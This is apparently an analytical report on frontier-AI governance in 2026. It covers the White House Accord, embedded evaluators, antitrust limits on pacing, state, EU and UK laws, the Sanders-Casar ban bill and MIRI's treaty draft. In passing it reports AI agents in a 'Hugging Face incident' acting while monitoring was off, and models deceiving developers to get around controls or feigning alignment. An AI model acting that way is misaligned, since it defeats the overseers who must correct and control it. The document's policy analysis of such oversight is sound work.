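On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the government's new term for AI in general. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of controls that each company promised to establish:

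- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

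The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both comply while undergoing checks of very different quality.

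None of the layers requires a company to slow down, which helps explain how Huang could sign the same page as Amodei, whose call he had opposed. The signatories wrote that codifying the measures in law might eventually make sense, but they immediately disagreed about what came next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

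### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began work at Anthropic soon afterwards. On 15 October the company announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier learn more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

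Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what it removed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks evaluators need financial and operational independence, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned.

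These conditions are sensible, but a company that invites its own evaluators cannot fully guarantee their independence. A bank's examiners are assigned by a regulator, which has legal powers to act if they find something wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, choose who examines them, and METR can only publish its findings. In the days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA notes that information a company considers vital intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits of its access.

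METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, discussed earlier, shows how much of what evaluators learn can stay hidden from the public. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies are doing something useful but have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, because even well-meaning companies have secrets to protect. The arrangement may still be enough to spot unsafe practices, but it does less to reassure rivals. A competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to trust figures on compute and training, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

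### The problem of competition law

US antitrust law makes the coordinated part of the plan harder. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, and that if the court thought this was the agreement's sole purpose, a safety justification would probably not make it lawful. An agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable would be a very different case legally.

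Competition specialists disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that existing law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe because they increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created their own problem by talking about a slowdown. According to Clubic, he says they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. Clubic also cites a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. A common standard for AI companies could create the same legal problem if they agreed never to exceed it.

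Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, speaking personally, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes similar views among former officials. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, formerly of the Justice Department, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

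The officials have a precedent in a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq points out that the statement covers warnings and defences but does not settle whether rivals may agree on capabilities, release dates or the speed of development. Developers can therefore probably already exchange incident reports and test each other's models. A shared limit on progress, the agreement Amodei most needs, is the most open to legal challenge.

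Government guidance would not remove the risk of private lawsuits either. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the leaders' public statements of 12 September formed an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case may fail because public endorsement is very different from a detailed plan to restrict output. Even so, the threat of years in court could discourage companies from writing down a common limit.

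An act of Congress would give more protection. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which the government would mediate or at least make possible. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt to legislate. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

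### Pressure from investors and outsiders

Even a lawful agreement would face pressure from investors. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, OpenAI announced a range of more independent AI products, and details emerged of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident safety decisions, though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth, so a chief executive who wants to slow down will have to justify it to them. Holland & Knight list directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks.

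A company outside the agreement can take customers, staff and investment from those inside it. Meta has signed the accord but did not endorse the slowdown, and an agreement among American developers would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei responds that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls can preserve that lead. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. The argument is convincing for a modest delay, but less so for a delay that outlasts the lead.

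Companies might also delay releases without slowing development. Delaying a release protects customers and is easy for outsiders to see, but the Hugging Face incident began during internal testing, and recursive self-improvement depends on models that researchers use inside a company. A developer could release nothing for a year and still advance quickly. Amodei wants evaluators to examine training for this reason, and OpenAI's pauses covered training as well as release. If companies promise only to test their products longer, they may not slow the most dangerous part of the race.

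### Too weak, or too convenient

Miotti sees no technical solution to alignment in sight, so he thinks an extra year of research would only postpone the disaster and that pacing cannot replace a prohibition. Mowshowitz supports pacing but doubts that the present measures are strong enough to constrain companies. He argues that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules but evaded their purpose, and that testing changes little unless someone can act on the results. Amodei accepts that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and in November he proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits and compulsory embedded evaluators. His voluntary measures are therefore interim steps, and their value depends partly on whether legislation passes.

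Other critics object that the plan serves the interests of those proposing it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not make the rules under an antitrust waiver. Ferguson suspects the companies of seeking barriers to entry, and Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. Such critics can point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while asking China to cooperate, which gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that the United States wants to hold China back.

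The accusation fits a legal limit better than a voluntary one. If only the leading companies slow down, smaller ones have a chance to catch up, so a voluntary limit is a poor barrier to entry. A legal limit that also bound new entrants could protect the leaders, especially if they had helped write it. One way to reduce that danger is to apply the rules only to frontier companies and have a public body, rather than the companies, set the limit and choose the evaluators.

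## National laws, from disclosure to prohibition

Unlike a voluntary limit, a law binds even the companies that would rather not slow down. Companies that obey the same law also haven't made an agreement that a court could find illegal under antitrust rules. A law's effect depends on the powers it creates, which the table ranks from disclosure to prohibition.

| Power | What a company must do | What changes in its decisions |
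|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report serious incidents | It still decides everything, but staff, investors and courts can judge what it decided |
| Risk assessment | Examine specified dangers before it trains, uses or releases a model | Managers have the dangers in writing before they commit money |
| Outside audit | Let someone else check the assessment | It no longer marks its own work |
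| Licensing | Wait for approval | It must show that the model is safe enough, and pays for any delay |
| Power to stop | Halt when the government orders it to | It may go ahead, but must allow for the chance of an order |
| Prohibition | Not build the system at all | No safety evidence makes the project lawful, so investors have nothing to fund |

The order of these laws, from disclosure to prohibition, only roughly matches their severity. Licensing keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it, whereas a power to stop allows the model's release unless the regulator acts. A strict licensing system can therefore restrain companies more than an emergency power that officials are afraid to use.

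### Laws on the books

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is stricter than the American state laws. Since August 2025, companies that bring new general-purpose models to the EU market have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers must test their models (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

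Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluations, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and send summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

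New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would also have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

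California's maximum penalty is $1 million, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, while the EU's maximum for the same company is $1.5 billion. A company will not give up a lead of several weeks to avoid a $1 million fine. Disclosure changes little unless other people react to it, for example when an employee resigns over a risk report or an investor reads one.

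### What is known about compliance

These laws are so new that most of the evidence on compliance comes from documents the companies wrote themselves. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

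Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 in addition to its existing responsible scaling policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that even a well-meaning company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own published framework, so a careful lawyer will keep legal promises separate from voluntary ones. But the penalty also gives companies a reason to promise the state as little as the law allows.

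The Hugging Face incident exposes another weakness in California's law, because it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report such an alarming incident. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents injured nobody and were taking a hacking test at the time.

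### Federal bills and executive power

Congress has passed no comparable law, although members of both parties have proposed some. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models.

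A shutdown switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI could have shut down its agents during tests in July, but its usual monitoring was not running on those tests. The FRONTIER Act's audits might have found that gap beforehand.

Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill comes closer to licensing. It would require the Department of Energy to run compulsory tests of the most powerful models and would fine companies that do not comply at least $1 million a day, as Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports. The Senate referred it to committee in September 2025. A year later, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills.

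The executive branch has acted faster, but mostly through voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Miotti attributes the order to alarm over Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from wide release in April because of its hacking ability. Because companies may decline to take part, the order does not require even disclosure. The White House Accord in September added more promises, also without penalties.

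The same government may also have used a much harsher power, export controls. Miotti writes in Persuasion that after Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the administration used these controls to bar foreign nationals from using the two models, which forced Anthropic to disable both. Miotti campaigns for prohibition and cites no order, so the claim needs confirmation. Anthropic has since released later versions of Fable to the public, so any such restriction did not last. If the account is right, the US government can already take a model off the market without an AI safety law. But export controls depend on who uses a model and where, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous inside the company that built it.

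### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation that uses most of the ladder. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them, and disclose serious incidents to the public.
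2. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies test models for dangers to national security, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. After training a new frontier model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.
5. Authorities can stop companies from training or using extremely capable models that do not meet safety standards.

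Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* adds that the second principle includes authority to block unsafe models. Amodei argues that one careless company can endanger the public even if most behave well. He points to aviation and medicines as industries where governments do not rely on good intentions.

The first principle closes a gap in the EU's law, whose duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do harm before it has any customers.

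Mowshowitz supports the principles, but his doubts about reports and tests that change nothing apply here too. Someone has to decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. He considers embedded evaluators part of the answer, and the power to block a model under Amodei's second principle would be another part. But a regulator could use that power well only if it had staff who could contradict the company's experts.

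Amodei and Mowshowitz both support liability. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but says it is not enough on its own, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

The fourth principle is the most original. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. A waiting period would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend that period. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

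During the 60- to 90-day wait, staff would continue research with the previous model and could use the new one for safety and alignment work. The rule limits how often a new model can be used to build the next. Suppose AI research became so fast that each model could build a better one in a week. Without a limit, there would be 52 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait there would be about five, and with a 90-day wait fewer than four. If a generation takes six months anyway, as when people still do much of the work, the rule slows progress far less. This is a sensible design for a danger that may arrive suddenly, because lawmakers do not have to predict when.

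The rule does not limit the size of each step, so one generation could still bring a dangerous leap. It also requires a definition of a new model. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 this autumn, and companies often keep training a model after its release. If every update restarted the waiting period, the newest model might never be available for research, but if updates did not count, a company could present a new model as an update. The exemption for safety work is also hard to define, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. Inspectors would have to understand a company's research in detail to judge which work qualifies, so the speed limit depends on the evaluators in the third principle.

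Anthropic is trying a milder version. It bars each newly trained frontier model from capability research for 14 days, which would still allow about 17 generations in the imaginary year above. It has also postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work is not finished. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

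Casar, a sponsor of the main American prohibition bill, was not satisfied. "Blog posts are nice," he replied. "Laws are better."

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also immediately freeze the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has enough staff and has written safety rules. The freeze covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that level, so the freeze would cover nearly every new frontier model.

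After the freeze, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and regulators could examine their systems, enter their facilities and question their staff. Each company would submit its plans before starting development and get approval before releasing the result to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Individuals who break the ban or the freeze could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders says he modelled on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The government could also seize and destroy the company's technology. Prison matters here because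 a company may treat a fine as a cost of winning the race and pass it on to shareholders, but its engineers and executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves.

The freeze has no fixed end date, which gives whoever controls the new department a great deal of power. A president could prolong the freeze by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write lenient rules. Congress could also prolong it by refusing to fund the department, without anyone having voted for a longer freeze.

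The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although some current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Would it ban a model that already exists?

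Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, narrowed their description of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which describes AGI as well as superintelligence. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires that a system exceed human performance across "most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

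Even the narrower test does not specify which humans and which tasks count. Suppose an examiner lists 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats an average adult at 80, an average professional at 55 and the best specialist at 20. The model exceeds human performance at most tasks when compared with the average adult or professional, but falls far short when compared with the best specialists. The choice of tasks could also reverse the result. Anthropic's model is far better than a skilled person at making a training program run fast, but much weaker at choosing which research problems to work on. An examiner who split programming into 30 tasks and counted research judgement as one would therefore reach a different answer from one who did the opposite.

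On the most literal reading, which compares a model with an average adult on short computer tasks, current frontier models probably meet the definition, but they probably don't if compared with leading experts on projects that last for weeks. Casar clearly does not intend the literal reading, as he said that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." But courts interpret the words of a statute, and US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Defence lawyers would certainly argue that this one is too vague if their clients faced 20 years in prison.

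The second part of the definition avoids a comparison with humans but is no easier to test, because nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, and experts disagree about what such tests prove.

Current models are more likely to fall under another part of the bill. Casar says the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. He also says it bans "AI building AI". Current models can deceive people, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a strict reading could outlaw models on sale today, whether or not they are superintelligent. Stan, however, describes a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign for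 regulators, which would be a much weaker rule than a ban. The new department, advised by a board of scientists, would do much to define these terms in practice, and courts would decide individual prosecutions.

### The British bill

On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, had drafted. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In ControlAI's draft, those authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not refer to outperforming people at tasks.

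Under this definition, a narrow hacking system that could defeat the security services would be unlawful, but a system that outperformed every scientist would be lawful if it could not defeat them. The definition matches ControlAI's main fear more closely than a test of general intelligence does, but it too might cover an existing model. Miotti reports that General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, confirmed that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If a similar model could do the same in Britain, a prosecutor could argue that it can already circumvent the intelligence services.

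ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* tries to act before a system reaches that point by regulating three kinds of precursor:

- Precursor resources are measurable inputs, starting with compute. Major suppliers would keep a register of their customers and what they use the compute for.
- Precursor skills are abilities that a system can exercise without meaningful human direction. They include cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.
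- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names automated AI research, when AI chooses or materially influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each major stage.

It would be a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, or to facilitate its development. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill would count as facilitating it. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would order the destruction of the models and equipment involved. Automated AI research would carry the same penalties. Defendants could not use the work's intended benefits as a defence.

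New frontier models are usually better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws, so these rules could stop much ordinary frontier development in Britain long before anyone built a superintelligence. They could also apply to a developer who trained an AI to break into systems so that the owners could repair them. The rule on automated research would still let AI do most of the work if people approved the aims and methods at each major stage, but a careless company could have a manager approve everything without reading it.

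The draft gives most of the initial decisions to the home secretary, who would name further precursors, prescribe precautions and send inspectors. The home secretary could suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that a company had broken the law or was likely to. An emergency direction could stop a company for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. But the home secretary would have to publish the evidence for the prescribed precautions, review it at least every six months, and explain each renewal of an emergency direction to Parliament. Courts would decide whether anyone was guilty of a crime.

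*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the UK government will not back the bill, though it is considering narrower measures. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading and expected it to get little further.

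Ministers have also rejected a smaller step proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. His amendment to a cybersecurity bill would let the government order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. A spokesperson replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Another proposed amendment, which Sobel supports, would define superintelligence differently again, as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system would have to be able to do all three, and the last leaves a lot of room for legal dispute.

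The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since become more alarmed. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and calls for international agreement on guardrails, including independent checks on developers. It does not commit the government to a new law.

ControlAI has also drafted an American bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says the group has shared the bill with congressional offices in both parties. He describes it as a ban on superintelligence that lets other AI development continue, including for defence, and contrasts it with "pacing" all AI.

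### Slow laws and powerful officials

Legislatures may be too slow for any of these measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but companies need not comply until January 2027, by which time several generations of models will have been released and replaced.

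Lawmakers can answer this by creating powers in advance, so that an official can act within days when a danger appears. The British draft does this through emergency directions, and Amodei's waiting period would apply automatically to each new model. But acting quickly requires giving officials discretion, which raises a different objection. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could stop it. A government could use such a power to punish a company it disliked or to favour a national champion.

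Courts, fixed time limits and published reasons reduce that danger. The British draft has some of these safeguards, while Amodei's outline is too brief to include many. They help little if an official acts too late. When companies know far more than the regulator, acting too late is as likely as acting too harshly.

Le Pogam also argues that companies with many lawyers will write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. This is more plausible for some laws than for others. Disclosure and audits cost a large company little, so it can easily support them, and Mowshowitz expects such companies to be good at gaming them. The Sanders-Casar freeze would stop the leading companies from building their next models, which no incumbent would choose. The charters that follow are a greater worry, because a company with a large compliance department will find one much easier to get. Exempting smaller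 companies would help newcomers only until they grew large enough to compete.

### Development abroad and lost benefits

The British government rejected the kill switch partly because blocking models at home would not stop anyone from building or misusing them elsewhere. That is a serious objection if Britain acts alone. ControlAI's draft covers a project if a substantial part of the work happens in the United Kingdom, so a London laboratory could not escape the law by renting computers in Texas unless it also moved its researchers. The EU has more leverage over foreign companies because it controls access to a large market, but a company may be willing to keep a model out of Europe while using it for research in California.

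The United States has more power, because most of the leading developers are there and would find it hard to move their chips and staff. The remaining worry is China, because Amodei reckons that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days fits within that lead, particularly since research continues during it. A freeze that lasted until a new department was ready could easily use up the whole lead. Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, and the bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement. Miotti also pairs a national ban with action abroad, starting with agreements between countries. But the bill's freeze would begin at once, while an agreement might take years. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could be catastrophic may still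 prefer to stop first, because they consider losing the lead less bad than causing the catastrophe.

The benefits lost under a law also depend on which models it covers. Casar expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs, and says the bill would not pause all AI. A hospital could keep using its present tools, and researchers could build specialised ones below the threshold. But they would have to do without better general models, which might prove the most useful for medicine. The British draft also requires developers to manage abilities that could transfer to a dangerous skill. Knowing how to design a drug may help someone design a pathogen, so this requirement could restrict valuable biology. However, the home secretary must explain why the precautions go no further than the threat requires.

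### Federal law against state law

In the United States, a federal law could also leave the public with less protection than before, because federal law overrides state law on the same subject, a principle called preemption. Companies would face one standard instead of up to fifty, which has some merit when the same model serves the whole country. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block state regulation of AI without putting any federal rules in its place, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

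More recent proposals offer something in exchange. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have left state transparency laws for the largest models in place, and mentions a new one in Illinois. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies, still objected that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up other consumer protections. Steinhauser wanted the states to keep leading.

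Amodei says any federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier AI but would accept a single federal rule for issues like deepfakes and content labels. The case for letting states experiment is strongest while Congress does little, because state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier AI. It would be weaker if Congress passed something like Amodei's five principles. Fifty different waiting periods for the same model would add little to safety, and a company could satisfy them all by observing the longest.

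## An international agreement to halt superintelligence

A national ban leaves developers in other countries free to continue, so people who want a complete halt usually want a treaty as well. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen proposed articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the advance of general AI, possibly for decades.

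The draft by Scher and colleagues follows a 2025 book by their coworkers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, because governments already demand strict precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters, for example in the nuclear industry.

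### Members and decisions

Under Article I, each member promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it or making material progress towards it. Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets this definition, and the Sanders-Casar bill has the same problem. But the definition matters much less in the agreement, which treats unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits on training as an attempt to build superintelligence.

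Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, who can add other members. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who coordinate inspections and keep the technical rules up to date. In an emergency, the head of that body can act alone to change the limits for thirty days. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

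### Limits on training

Article IV sets a compute cap, a legal ceiling on the compute used to train a model.

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
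| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar freeze would begin. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times as much compute as it allows. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better methods make models of the same size more capable. The Technical Body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. It could also test new models under Article XIII and use the results to revise the limits.

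People could keep using the models that already exist. To prevent anyone from secretly training a larger one, Articles V to VII require members to move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored facilities, track new chips and let inspectors check how the chips are used.

### Restricted research

A compute cap weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in nine years, and nobody would need permission to train it. A later MIRI analysis suggests the factor may be closer to 60, which would shorten the nine years to a little over two. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor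 of about seven.

Article VIII therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which would be prohibited. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

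Each country would have an agency to penalise violations. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them may have a good idea.

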